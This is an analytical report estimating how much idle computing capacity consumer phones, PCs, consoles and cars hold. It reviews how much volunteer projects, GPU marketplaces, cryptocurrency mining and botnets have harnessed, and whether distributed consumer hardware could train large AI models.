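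These studies are 20 to 40 years old, and they measured CPUs, whereas most of today's rated capacity is in graphics and neural processors. Computers also go to sleep more readily now. *Somniloquy* (Cucurull, 2012) reports that home PCs were on 34% of the time and in use for half of that, so they were on but unused for about four hours a day. Offices left 67% of their PCs on outside working hours. *Sleepless in Seattle No Longer* (Reich, Goraczko and colleagues) explains that employees and IT departments wanted to be able to reach the machines at any time.

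Averages also hide how unevenly people use their computers. Meters on 64 computers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2012 showed that desktops were used for an average of 7.3 hours a day, but the median was 4.2. A minority of computers that run almost all day probably provide much of the computing time that other people could borrow.

Fraunhofer USA (2022) reports that Americans used their home desktops for 5.7 hours a day in 2020, up from 5.2 in 2017. Owners attributed 1.4 of those hours to the pandemic, so without it the figure would have been about 4.3. External monitors were active for 9.3 hours a day, which may mean that many computers stay awake well after people stop using them.

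### Consoles and cars

CTA, the American consumer electronics trade association, reports that active use of game consoles has risen by 10% since 2020. This is weak evidence of how long consoles are on but unused. Of 113 American consoles metered in 2012, a few ran nearly 24 hours a day, and a substantial share of console use took place with the television off. Newer consoles usually enter a low-power rest mode automatically, so they are probably available for less time.

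Without survey data, the time cars sit idle can only be estimated roughly. A car that covers 20,000 kilometers a year at an average of 40 kilometers per hour moves for 500 hours and is parked 94% of the time. But the driving computer is normally asleep while the car is parked, and many parked cars aren't plugged in. An electric car driven that far needs only about 1.3 hours of charging a day at 7 kilowatts, so its owner may not plug it in every night.

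### Phones on the charger

Phones are nearly always on, but they are mostly plugged in at night. In *Computing While Charging*, Arslan, Singh and colleagues (2012) proposed using them for computing during those hours. They measured how long phones would be available with an Android app that logged whether a phone was plugged in, unplugged or shut down, and how much data it sent and received. According to the summary in CERN's *A Volunteered Computing Platform*, phones stayed plugged in for about 30 minutes at a time by day and 7 hours at night. They transferred less than 2 megabytes of data overnight, so their owners were unlikely to be using them, and users had at least three hours of idle charging a night.

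Google has since found similar results. Phones took an average of 107 minutes to charge fully and then stayed on the charger for another 302 minutes, for a total of 6.8 hours.

In a survey of 1,000 recent American phone buyers, reported by Android Authority (2022), 64% said they charged their phones overnight. *Characterizing Smartphone Power Management in the Wild* (2016) seems to contradict this, since phones stayed connected after reaching full charge in only 3% of the charging events it recorded, or about one night in 17 for someone who charges twice a day. The most likely explanation is that the study relied on updates to the battery level, and a full phone on a charger produces few of them.

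### Where the eight hours come from

Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues write in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) that phones and laptops are idle for eight hours a day on average. They want to use devices only while the devices are charging, so the figure should describe charging time. They cite a page of smartphone usage statistics from the marketing site Backlinko. In a July 2025 paper, Xue and colleagues cite Backlinko's statistics for a figure of three to six hours of phone use a day, which would leave 18 to 21 idle hours.

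The July paper also assumes eight hours, but cites three other sources. Arslan and colleagues' study and the Google study support about seven hours for phones. The third source, an Apple press release announcing new laptop chips, is unlikely to include data on how long people charge their laptops. So eight hours is slightly too high for phones and has no clear support for laptops.

The estimate also counts all the time a phone spends on the charger, but a phone that computes during the first two hours charges more slowly. Waiting until the battery is full leaves about five hours for computing.

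Short nights also matter because every device that leaves interrupts the work. The December paper assumes that 1% of devices drop out each hour, so a group of 1,024 loses one about every six minutes. If phones stay for seven hours and then leave for the day, about 14% leave per hour on average, and the group loses one about every 25 seconds. Most would leave in the morning, so a scheduler could plan for their departure.

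### An idle hour is not an hour at full speed

The July paper estimates that 69 phones or 15 laptops, each working eight hours a day, can replace one H100 that works all day. It credits the H100 with 267 trillion FLOP/s, so each phone would have to sustain about 11.6 trillion. But in the paper's own training test, described earlier, a phone managed about 0.175 trillion. At that speed, replacing the H100 would take around 4,600 phones. (This is somewhat unfair to the phone, because an H100 would also run far below 267 trillion on such a small model.)

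The laptop figure has a similar problem. Fifteen laptops are enough only if each is as fast as an M2 Ultra desktop, but the laptop in the test ran at about a fortieth of that speed.

The December paper rates phones at 5 to 7 trillion FLOP/s. Its table of training times divides the same amount of work by the rated speed of a phone, a laptop and a data-center chip, which assumes that all three run at 100% of their peak. No chip sustains that for hours, and phones are the least able to.

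A phone has no fan to remove heat, so its chip reaches top speed only in short bursts, such as when it processes a photo. Xue and colleagues mention this problem but don't measure it. Their test ran for almost an hour at 10 watts, and the phone reached about a tenth of its GPU's peak of roughly 1.7 trillion FLOP/s. The fan-cooled workstation card reached no higher a share of its own peak, so the small size of the model probably limited the phone's speed more than heat did.

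For a neural processor, a better guide is the test by Cai and colleagues, in which a cooled phone reached about a third of the processor's probable rating. A quarter seems a reasonable guess for a phone that has been running for several hours in a warm bedroom. For a fast phone, that would be about 12 TOPS and draw roughly 4 watts, assuming the same efficiency as in the earlier comparison with data centers.

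Heat and repeated draining both age a battery. *Junkyard Computing* (2021) describes using discarded phones as servers, and estimates that their batteries would need attention every 1.2 to 2.3 years, at about ten minutes of labor per phone. Those phones ran partly on battery power so that they could charge when electricity was cleanest. A phone that computes only while plugged in avoids most of the draining, but not the heat. Phones can't do much work unplugged anyway, since at 10 watts the Pixel 3A in that study would empty its battery in little more than an hour.

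Phone makers control what an app may do in the background through the operating system. Android runs maintenance jobs when a phone is charging, idle and on Wi-Fi, according to the technology site KOCPC. In 2013, a volunteer project that IBM supported used similar conditions. Its app accepted work only when the phone was on Wi-Fi, plugged in and nearly fully charged (GCN, 2013). Requiring a nearly full battery would be a mistake now, because many phones pause charging at around 80% and finish just before their owner wakes, so the app might get minutes of computing time instead of hours.

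Apple is a bigger obstacle because it still tightly limits background work on iPhones, which supply almost half of all phones' 8-bit capacity by the central count. CERN slides from about ten years ago list technical and legal barriers to volunteer computing on iPhones, including restrictions on multitasking. Console makers also decide which programs can run on their machines.

Memory is also a limit. Xue and colleagues put the memory available to a phone app at 512 megabytes. Cai and colleagues ran a model of about 3.5 gigabytes on a phone, so that limit can't be universal, but an app that takes several gigabytes overnight may force other apps to close.

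**Charger losses.** A wired charger and the phone's charging circuit together deliver 72% to 87% of the electricity they draw, and a wireless charger delivers 58% to 72%. A phone that computes at 4 watts therefore takes between 4.6 and 6.9 watts from the wall. In Google's study, phones and their chargers together use 3.1 times as much energy as the phones alone, compared with 1.1 times for computers in a cloud data center. But most of the phones' overhead comes from chargers that draw power when the phone is full or absent, which they do whether or not the phone computes. The multiple for the additional computing is about 1.15 to 1.7, which is still worse than the data center's.

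### An estimate for each type of device

The idle capacity of each type of device is

**rated capacity × share of hours available × sustained share of peak**

The sustained share allows for heat and for the usual gap between rated and measured speed on suitable work, but not for losses from slow connections, limited memory or devices dropping out. For phones as owners use them now, this gives 26.3 million H100e × 5/24 × 25%, or about 1.4 million H100e.

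The table gives two estimates. The first counts only the hours when devices are already on, plugged in, connected and unused. The second assumes that owners leave devices on and plugged in whenever they can, and that manufacturers allow the computing work.

| Device class | Rated (million H100e) | Hours a day, now / if left on | Sustained share | Idle capacity now (million H100e) | Idle capacity if left on (million H100e) |
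|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 26.3 | 5 / 7 | 25% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Tablets | 3.2 | 3 / 12 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| PCs with integrated graphics | 3.8 | 3 / 12 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| PCs with gaming GPUs | 10.1 | 4 / 18 | 60% | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Consoles | 1.7 | 1 / 20 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Vehicles | 1.7 | 0 / 8 | 60% | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **47** | | | **2.7** | **8.8** |

Only the hours for phones come fairly directly from measurements. The four hours for gaming PCs match the older figure for home PCs, and the three hours for other PCs allow for both laptops that sleep and office machines that don't. The remaining hours and most of the sustained shares are assumptions. Gaming PCs, consoles and cars get a higher sustained share than phones because they have fans or liquid cooling and can run under heavy load for hours.

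Estimates of the current total range from about 0.6 million to about 7 million H100e, depending on the hours and sustained shares used. The low estimate uses 3 hours and a 10% sustained share for phones, 1 hour and 40% for gaming PCs, and similarly low values for the rest. The high estimate uses 7 hours and 40% for phones, 8 hours and 80% for gaming PCs, and similarly high values for the rest. Neither estimate includes the uncertainty in rated capacity.

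Phones supply half of the idle capacity available now. If owners left all their devices on, gaming PCs would supply half of the total, because a desktop can run all day but a phone has to be unplugged when its owner leaves. So a project that could persuade people to leave their devices on would gain more from gamers than from phone owners.

If the average gaming card draws 170 watts, like an RTX 3060, running 250 million of them for 18 hours a day would take an average of 32 gigawatts, not counting the rest of each PC. The cards would provide 4.5 million H100e of sustained capacity and use more than half as much power as the whole 2026 stock of AI chips would need.

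The table's figures are also averages over the day. In any one country, most phones become available at night and unavailable in the morning, so a project would need volunteers in many time zones to keep its capacity steady.

### Data-center chips stand idle too

Data centers don't use all of their capacity either. *Drowsy-DC* (Bacou, Todeschi and Tchana, 2019) reports that server loads above 50% are rare in practice, even when operators pack several customers' work onto the same machines. DataCentreNews UK reports an analysis by Computle, which rents out cloud workstations, suggesting that much of their capacity may sit unused for most of the week. The sample was small, and Computle has a commercial interest in the result.

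Neither finding applies directly to AI chips, which cost far more than ordinary servers and whose owners try hard to keep them busy. But about 35 million H100e of AI chips will be running at the end of 2026. If those chips can sustain 60% of their peak, as the table assumes for gaming PCs, they can supply 21 million H100e. If they were idle only 13% of the time, their spare capacity would match that of all the world's consumer devices as owners leave them now.

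## How much has been harnessed in practice

Volunteer projects have never used more than about 0.1% of the rated capacity of the world's consumer devices. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, set the record in April 2020, and a stricter count puts that peak at about 0.02%. Paid schemes for idle gaming PCs have used less. Cryptocurrency mining once used about 4%, but many miners had bought their graphics cards to mine with.

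### How volunteer computing works

A volunteer installs a program that fetches a job from a project's server, runs it when the computer has spare capacity, and sends back the result. Each job is small and independent of the others. In SETI@home (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a job was 107 seconds of radio signal from one narrow band of frequencies. This was about half a megabyte of data, so even a slow home connection could supply a computer with hours of work.

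Some problems are harder to divide among many computers. Folding@home began with an algorithm that replaced one long simulation of a protein with thousands of short ones. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023) explain in *Folding@home* that if a protein folds in a single chance step, a thousand short simulations will produce about as many foldings as one simulation a thousand times as long. If the protein has to pass through several intermediate shapes, the short runs may all end before it folds, and the speedup is smaller. The researchers later addressed this by combining many short runs into a map of the protein's shapes and the odds of moving between them.

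The server can't trust the results, because home computers make errors and some volunteers cheat. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the usual remedy. BOINC, the software behind most volunteer projects, can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the answer if they agree. If they don't, it sends out a third copy. Running every job twice at least halves a project's useful capacity, so BOINC can also keep a record of each computer's reliability and check the reliable ones only occasionally. For simulations in which tiny rounding differences grow, it sends copies only to computers of the same type. Folding@home normally runs each job once.

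### SETI@home and BOINC

SETI@home ran on about 1 million computers at 60 trillion FLOP/s around 2004, according to *HEP@Home*. Anderson and Fedak put its sustained speed in February 2006 at 95.5 trillion FLOP/s. *Astrophysics in 2006* (2007) reports that a year later the project had just under 600,000 participants with over 1.3 million computers. The computer count probably includes machines that had stopped contributing, since Anderson and Fedak's sample had only about 330,000.

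Korpela and colleagues put SETI@home's speed at about 10^15 FLOP/s, from more than 100,000 computers. They don't date the figure, but it must come from the project's later years, when volunteers' graphics cards did much of the computing. SETI@home stopped sending out jobs in March 2020, and its team has since been analyzing the results.

Two 2018 estimates for BOINC as a whole differ by a factor of four. *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) gives 22.6 quadrillion FLOP/s from 858,000 computers belonging to 175,000 volunteers. Anderson gives 93 quadrillion from about 700,000 devices with 560,000 GPUs. His figure covers volunteer computing in general, so it may include Folding@home, which doesn't use BOINC, but then it would be odd for his device count to be the lower of the two. By either estimate, volunteers supplied less than 0.005% of consumer capacity at the time.

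### The PlayStation 3

In March 2007, Sony released a version of Folding@home for its PlayStation 3 console. Before that, about 200,000 PCs had given the project roughly 250 trillion FLOP/s, according to Sony Computer Entertainment's *PLAYSTATION®3 Enables Folding@home to be Recognized by Guinness World Records* (2007). In September 2007, the project passed one quadrillion FLOP/s. ABC News' *Folding@Home Protein Project Hits a Petaflop* lists 804 trillion from PlayStations, 163 trillion from Windows PCs and 43 trillion from graphics cards.

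Sony counted more than 670,000 registered PlayStation users. But Anderson's *Exa-Scale Volunteer Computing* attributes the milestone to 40,000 consoles, 6% of the number registered. Each console ran at about 20 billion FLOP/s, roughly a tenth of its chip's rating.

Sony had shipped about 5.5 million PlayStation 3s by then, so around 12% of owners had signed up, a far higher share than among PC owners. The software was easy to find on the console, and every console ran it the same way. Even so, fewer than 1% of PlayStations were running the software at any one time.

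Folding@home reached about 5 quadrillion FLOP/s in 2009, according to Beberg and Pande (2009), in *Folding@home*. Sony ended the PlayStation version in November 2012. It said that 15 million users had contributed over 100 million hours, an average of less than seven hours each. (The hours are hard to square with the 2007 figures, because 40,000 consoles running nonstop would reach 100 million in under four months.)

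### What the 2020 record counts

Folding@home turned to coronavirus research in early 2020 and grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. In April it announced a speed of about 2.4 exaFLOP/s, in a post quoted by Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). The more exact figure is 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

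This was an estimate: the project counted devices and multiplied by an assumed speed for each type. Two choices made the result larger.

Folding@home publishes its computing power in two units. "Native" FLOP are the operations a graphics card performs, and "x86" FLOP are the operations an ordinary PC processor would need for the same calculation. A graphics card can compute an exponential in one operation, which Folding@home's *FLOPS* counts as 20 x86 FLOP. Most operations are simple ones that count the same in both units, so the x86 total is about twice the native total.

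*Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces the project's statistics for 25 March 2020, which give 0.77 native exaFLOP/s and 1.55 x86 exaFLOP/s. The announcement that week used the x86 figure. The April figure was almost certainly in x86 exaFLOP/s too, which would make it about 1.2 exaFLOP/s native.

The second choice was the period over which to count devices. The March statistics include every device that had returned a result in the previous 50 days, even if its owner had since quit. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) used a three-day window. They found about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores, with a peak of 1.01 exaFLOP/s in x86 terms. At their assumed native speeds of 1.672 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and 0.0127 trillion per core, the same devices total about 0.53 exaFLOP/s.

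Consumer devices had a total 32-bit capacity of about 2,800 exaFLOP/s in April 2020, if the central estimate for late 2026 is right and the total grew 25% a year.

| Count of the 2020 peak | ExaFLOP/s | Share of consumer capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced figure: x86, probably 50 days | 2.43 | 0.09% |
| Announced figure converted to native FLOP | 1.2 | 0.04% |
| Three days, x86 | 1.01 | 0.04% |
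| Three days, native | 0.53 | 0.02% |

The last row gives the best estimate of the capacity the project had running at once. It could understate those machines' rated capacity by a factor of two or three, because Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed that each GPU was only a third as fast as a good card from 2014. If about 6% of rated capacity was idle and available, as it is now, Folding@home used about 0.3% of that available capacity.

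Most of this was consumer hardware. Windows machines supplied 89% of the x86 total in March 2020. Linux machines, which would include most of the servers lent by companies and universities, supplied 11%.

Counts of volunteers are less precise than counts of machines. The National Science Foundation's *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19* reports 4.5 million volunteers, while Zimmerman and colleagues report over a million. The larger number may include everyone who ever signed up.

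Folding@home is still running, but most of its volunteers have left. One of its larger teams, run by readers of the hardware site AnandTech, had 1,481 active users on its busiest day in April 2020. Its best month for users since then was January 2024, with 83, according to StefanR5R in *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026*. Yet the team set its points record that same month. The remaining members are enthusiasts with fast graphics cards, and a few dozen of them now score more points than the 2020 crowd did, although points are an imperfect measure of work done.

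### Marketplaces and training networks

Salad, a company that pays gamers to let it rent out their PCs while they aren't playing, has advertised about 60,000 GPUs active each day. If these match the average gaming GPU in the count by device, their combined rated speed is 0.6 exaFLOP/s at 32 bits, or 0.005% of consumer capacity. That is an upper limit on the capacity used, since a GPU can be active on a given day without running all day or having a paying customer.

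Other marketplaces mix consumer and data-center hardware. Vast.ai lists gaming cards in people's homes beside servers in professional data centers, and customers can choose to see only the data-center machines. The advertised size of such networks is poor evidence of how much computing they can supply. In 2024 io.net, which pays GPU owners in cryptocurrency, had to purge large numbers of fake GPUs from its list.

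The networks built for decentralized training are faster but use little consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) identifies Covenant AI's Templar as the largest active one, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is equivalent to about 1,500 H100s running at the 30% utilization and 8-bit precision that Epoch AI assumes for data centers. The largest data centers at the time were about 300 times faster.

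Epoch AI doesn't break down who owns Templar's chips, but the model was too large for most home computers to train. It had 72 billion parameters, and each participant kept a complete copy. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameters themselves and the running totals used to adjust them. Each participant would therefore need about 1,150 gigabytes, the combined memory of 14 H100s or 96 RTX 3060 gaming cards. That requires a server full of data-center chips, which is easier to rent than to own. Consumer devices therefore probably supplied close to none of Templar's computing power.

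INTELLECT-1, an earlier model from the company Prime Intellect, was similar, trained on at most 14 servers with eight H100s each. Pluralis Research is the main exception. Its method splits the model itself among the participants, so it can use gaming cards. Pluralis and volunteers have trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, a tenth the size of Templar's.

"Decentralized" usually describes where the chips are and who controls them, so decentralized computing doesn't necessarily use chips that would otherwise sit idle in someone's home. Epoch AI considers the spare time of AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s as a possible supply.

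### Botnets

Criminals have assembled larger groups of consumer devices than any volunteer project, without the owners' consent. In 2010 Dutch police dismantled Bredolab, which they said had infected at least 30 million computers. That was about 2% of the PCs in use, though not all were infected at once. The US Justice Department linked 911 S5, which it shut down in 2024, to more than 19 million internet addresses. One computer can have many addresses over the years, and the department gave the number of computers only as "millions". In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, which it said had compromised over 10 million Android devices, mostly TV boxes and similar products.

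These numbers are a rough guide to how many devices a network can reach when it doesn't need their owners' consent, but not to how much computing it can do. A cheap TV box has a slow phone-type processor, a weak GPU and one or two gigabytes of memory. If each box does 50 billion FLOP/s, which is a guess, 10 million of them do 0.5 exaFLOP/s, about as much as 40,000 RTX 3060s.

Routers are much slower, because they mainly forward data and many have no circuits for floating-point arithmetic. If a router performs a billion operations per second, a million routers together match one H100 chip doing 16-bit arithmetic. Criminals want such devices for their internet connections, which are worth about as much on a cheap device as on an expensive one.

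### Bitcoin's $30 billion

Epoch AI uses two precedents to judge how large a decentralized training network could become. One is Folding@home, whose reported 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s Epoch AI uses without adjustment. The other is Bitcoin, whose miners compete for payments by computing enormous numbers of hashes, short codes derived from blocks of data.

The mining company IREN told investors in 2024 that adding a billion billion hashes per second cost $30 million, including the buildings and power supply. At that rate, the whole network, which ran at 943 times that speed, would cost about $28 billion. Epoch AI estimates that this sum would pay for an AI data center of about one gigawatt. It concludes that today's largest training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The growth would be smaller measured against Templar, because Folding@home's peak was less than three times as fast as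 Templar and the biggest data centers are about 300 times as fast.

Bitcoin machines can't be used to train a model because their chips are designed to compute one kind of hash. Most of the machines are also in warehouses that companies built for them. The $30 billion is the price of replacing all the equipment with new machines, and miners may have paid a different amount.

Bitcoin is still good evidence of how much money an open network can attract when it pays well, but it is poor evidence that such a network can harness idle consumer devices, and its history even suggests the opposite. People first mined bitcoins on home PCs, then on gaming cards, and then, starting in 2013, on specialized chips that made both unprofitable. A network that pays enough to attract gamers will also attract companies with cheaper electricity and better hardware.

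Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer precedent because people mined most of it on gaming cards until September 2022. In its last months of mining, the network computed about 900 trillion hashes per second. An RTX 3060 computes about 50 million, so the network was equivalent to about 18 million of them. At the average rated speed of gaming GPUs, that many cards would have a capacity of 180 exaFLOP/s, about 4% of the consumer total at the time and hundreds of times what Folding@home had running in 2020.

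No one knows how many of these graphics cards were in homes, and many would never have been bought without mining. The speed of Ethereum mining depended mainly on memory speed, so the cards did much less arithmetic than their ratings imply. Ethereum later dropped mining from its design, and no other use paid well enough to keep most of the cards running.

### Harvested fractions

| Network | Date | Speed (exaFLOP/s, 32-bit unless noted) | Share of consumer capacity | Consumer hardware |
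|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home | 2006 | 0.0001 | 0.002% | Mostly |
| Folding@home with PlayStation 3s | 2007 | 0.001 | 0.02% | Nearly all |
| BOINC and similar projects | 2018 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.001–0.005% | Mostly |
| Folding@home, running at once | 2020 | 0.5 | 0.02% | Mostly |
| Folding@home, as announced | 2020 | 2.4 (x86) | 0.09% | Mostly |
| Ethereum mining | 2022 | 180 (rated) | 4% | Gaming cards, but many in warehouses |
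| Salad | Mid-2020s | Up to 0.6 (rated) | Up to 0.005% | Nearly all |
| Templar | 2025 | 0.9 (16- or 8-bit) | Near 0% | Probably almost none |

(The shares for 2006 and 2007 use Hilbert and López's total for general-purpose computers. Including GPUs would make them about 30 times smaller.)

Anderson expected far more in his BOINC paper. He multiplied 2 billion PCs by 3 trillion FLOP/s each to get 6,000 exaFLOP/s, which assumes that every PC is a current model. He cited studies suggesting that 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and estimated its near-term potential at hundreds of exaFLOP/s. But the 700,000 devices then taking part were only 0.035% of those PCs. If 5% to 10% of people who hear about volunteer computing join and stay, fewer than 1% of PC owners had heard of it. More likely, most people who join soon stop, as most PlayStation users did.

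The price of electricity is one reason for volunteers to stop. Anderson estimates that a project can run on about $100,000 a year and get computing that would have cost $42 million from Amazon, mainly because volunteers pay for the machines and the power. A gaming PC that draws 250 watts all year uses about 2,200 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $370 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Paying owners doesn't necessarily solve this. If the PC rents for 5 cents an hour, the electricity costs more than 4 cents an hour. The marketplace also takes a fee, and the owner has to put up with wear, noise and heat.

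Voelz and colleagues mention other motives for volunteering, such as scientific curiosity, a personal connection to a disease, and gamers' enjoyment of technical challenges and competing for points. A few people feel these motives strongly, but many act on them only in an emergency. The number of active devices on Folding@home grew more than thirtyfold during the pandemic, when people were stuck at home and wanted to help.

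Projects also need enough suitable work to hand out. When volunteers rushed to Folding@home in 2020, the traffic strained its servers so much that its director, Greg Bowman, at first mistook the problem for a software bug.

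## What share could train an advanced model

In theory, about 1% of the world's phones, or 1% of its gaming PCs, could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Slow connections, small memories and dropouts raise the share of gaming PCs needed to between 2% and 10%. Nobody has shown that such a run is possible on phones. The largest known run on mostly consumer hardware used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times less than this model would need.

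### The minimum number of devices

The number of devices a training run needs is

**devices = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × share of time available × distribution efficiency × seconds)**

Distribution efficiency is the fraction of useful work left after the losses from spreading a job over many machines. Setting it to 100% gives a lower bound on the share of capacity needed to train the model.

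A training run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need about 58 million phones or 2.9 million gaming GPUs. This assumes that each phone has a peak of 2 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, twice the average 32-bit speed in the count by device, and runs at 30% utilization for eight hours a day. It would then average 0.2 trillion FLOP/s and do 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP over the whole period. A gaming GPU with a peak of 40 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, half the average 8-bit rating, would do 20 times as much on the same schedule. A data center would need about 39,000 H100s running around the clock at the same utilization.

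| Training run | FLOP | Phones (millions) | Share of phones | Gaming GPUs (millions) | Share of gaming GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 5.8 | 0.09% | 0.29 | 0.12% |
| California SB 53 threshold | 10^26 | 58 | 0.9% | 2.9 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 (2025), roughly | 6 × 10^26 | 350 | 5% | 17 | 7% |
| What a one-gigawatt site could do | 3 × 10^27 | 1,700 | 27% | 87 | 35% |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and SB 53 applies to developers of models above 10^26. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is approximate. Epoch AI says the largest decentralized runs used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest models of 2025 used about 1,000 times as much. It also estimates that a one-gigawatt site could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so the last row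 is probably the better guide to the largest runs of late 2026.

The estimates for phones overstate how much each could contribute, even before any losses from distributing the work. Phones sit idle on the charger for about five hours a day, not the eight assumed here. In the training test by Xue and colleagues, described earlier, a flagship phone from 2021 sustained about 0.175 trillion FLOP/s, compared with the 0.6 trillion assumed here for a working phone. At the measured speed for five hours a day, 10^26 FLOP would take about 320 million phones.

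### Upload speed

The simplest way to share a training run is data parallelism. Every participant holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After each batch, the participants average their gradients, which are the proposed changes to every parameter, so the copies stay identical.

Home internet connections are far too slow for devices to exchange the gradients of an advanced model at every update. Epoch AI uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per parameter, each device would transfer 43 trillion bits per update to send its gradients and receive the average. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits per second, so each update would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. To keep each exchange under ten minutes, the model could have no more than about 600 million parameters.

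One remedy is to average less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are averaged. They found that quality fell only slightly with up to 500 steps between averages. Averaging every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about 10.

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient as the number of copies grows. According to measurements by Charles and colleagues (2025), cited by Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, so the run needs 1.5 times as many FLOP for the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the requirement by another 1.5, a network with 10,000 copies needs six times as many FLOP as a single copy. This extrapolates far beyond eight copies,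 so the true factor could be much higher or lower.

Participants can also compress what they send by rounding each number to a few bits or sending only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), does both. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant saves whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so small changes that keep going in the same direction add up until they are large enough to send.

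Lidin and colleagues averaged every 30 steps. Combined with the compression, this reduces traffic about 4,400-fold, which would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to about 14 months. Other methods send part of the model while the chips are still computing, so the chips spend less time waiting.

Even so, a compressed run can need a much faster connection than most homes have. By the settings above, each participant in the Covenant-72B run uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round and downloaded the updates of up to 19 others, or about 37 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report that this took 70 seconds at no more than 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. But at 500 megabits per second, the download alone would take ten minutes. The reported time fits much better if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as fast.

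### Memory

Fewer exchanges and smaller messages don't reduce the memory each participant needs, because each still needs a full copy of the model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a phone app limited to 512 megabytes could train a model with only 32 million parameters, and a gaming card with 12 gigabytes could train one with 750 million.

A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a 10^26 FLOP run would train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. One copy of the model, with the data structures needed to train it, takes up nearly 15,000 gigabytes. That is the combined memory of 1,200 such gaming cards, or of 28,000 phones at the 512-megabyte limit.

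So consumer devices have to split the model. In pipeline parallelism, each device holds a few of the model's layers, computes their output and passes it to a device that holds the next layers. Corrections travel back through the same chain. SWARM, which Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, does this with unreliable machines by giving several devices the same layers and sending work to whichever are available. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) reports that SWARM trained a model of about 1.3 billion parameters over 200-megabit connections, with roughly a twofold slowdown.

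Larger models are easier to split across devices in one respect. If each layer becomes twice as wide, a device has twice as much to send but four times as much to compute, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting for the network. "SWARM Parallelism" calls this the square-cube law.

Pluralis Research, the company Long founded, has reduced the traffic further with a technique called Protocol Models. It restricts every layer's output to a small set of directions that all participants know in advance. A device then sends only the position along each direction, and the receiver can rebuild the full output exactly. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports using this technique to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Each layer's output has 5,120 numbers per token, but the devices sent only about 51. On a 200-megabit-per-second connection, this cuts the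 time to send a batch of 4,096 tokens, which is 671 megabits uncompressed, from more than three seconds to about 0.03 seconds.

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to split the work. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so different machines can train different experts. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a system called SPES that does this, and reports using it to train a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate GPUs. Each GPU had 48 gigabytes of memory, still more than almost any gaming card has.

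### Dropouts

Ordinary training software stops when one machine disappears, because all the others wait for its results. This happens regularly even in data centers. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Llama 3 405B, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about once every three hours. If 58 million phones each joined for one session a day, an average of 670 would leave every second.

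Avraham and colleagues built their system to keep running when devices drop out. Small coordinating programs, which need no GPU, send each batch through one device per group of layers and skip devices that have failed. Devices with the same layers periodically average a small fraction of their parameters in the background, and use a partial average if some don't respond. New devices download the current model while queued to join.

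In the Pluralis-8B run, devices joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, an average of one departure every 95 minutes. Departures would be far more frequent in a run on millions of phones. In separate tests on a model with a billion parameters, training tolerated devices that differed tenfold in speed. Training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of devices took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the failing devices were removed.

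### What the losses add up to for gaming GPUs

The Pluralis-8B run is the best available measurement of how efficiently distributed consumer hardware can train a model. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens per second for every trillion FLOP/s of the pool's rated speed. Per unit of rated speed, this was 63% of what Avraham and colleagues got from H100s in a data center. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the pool used about 22% of its rated speed, compared with 34% for the H100s.

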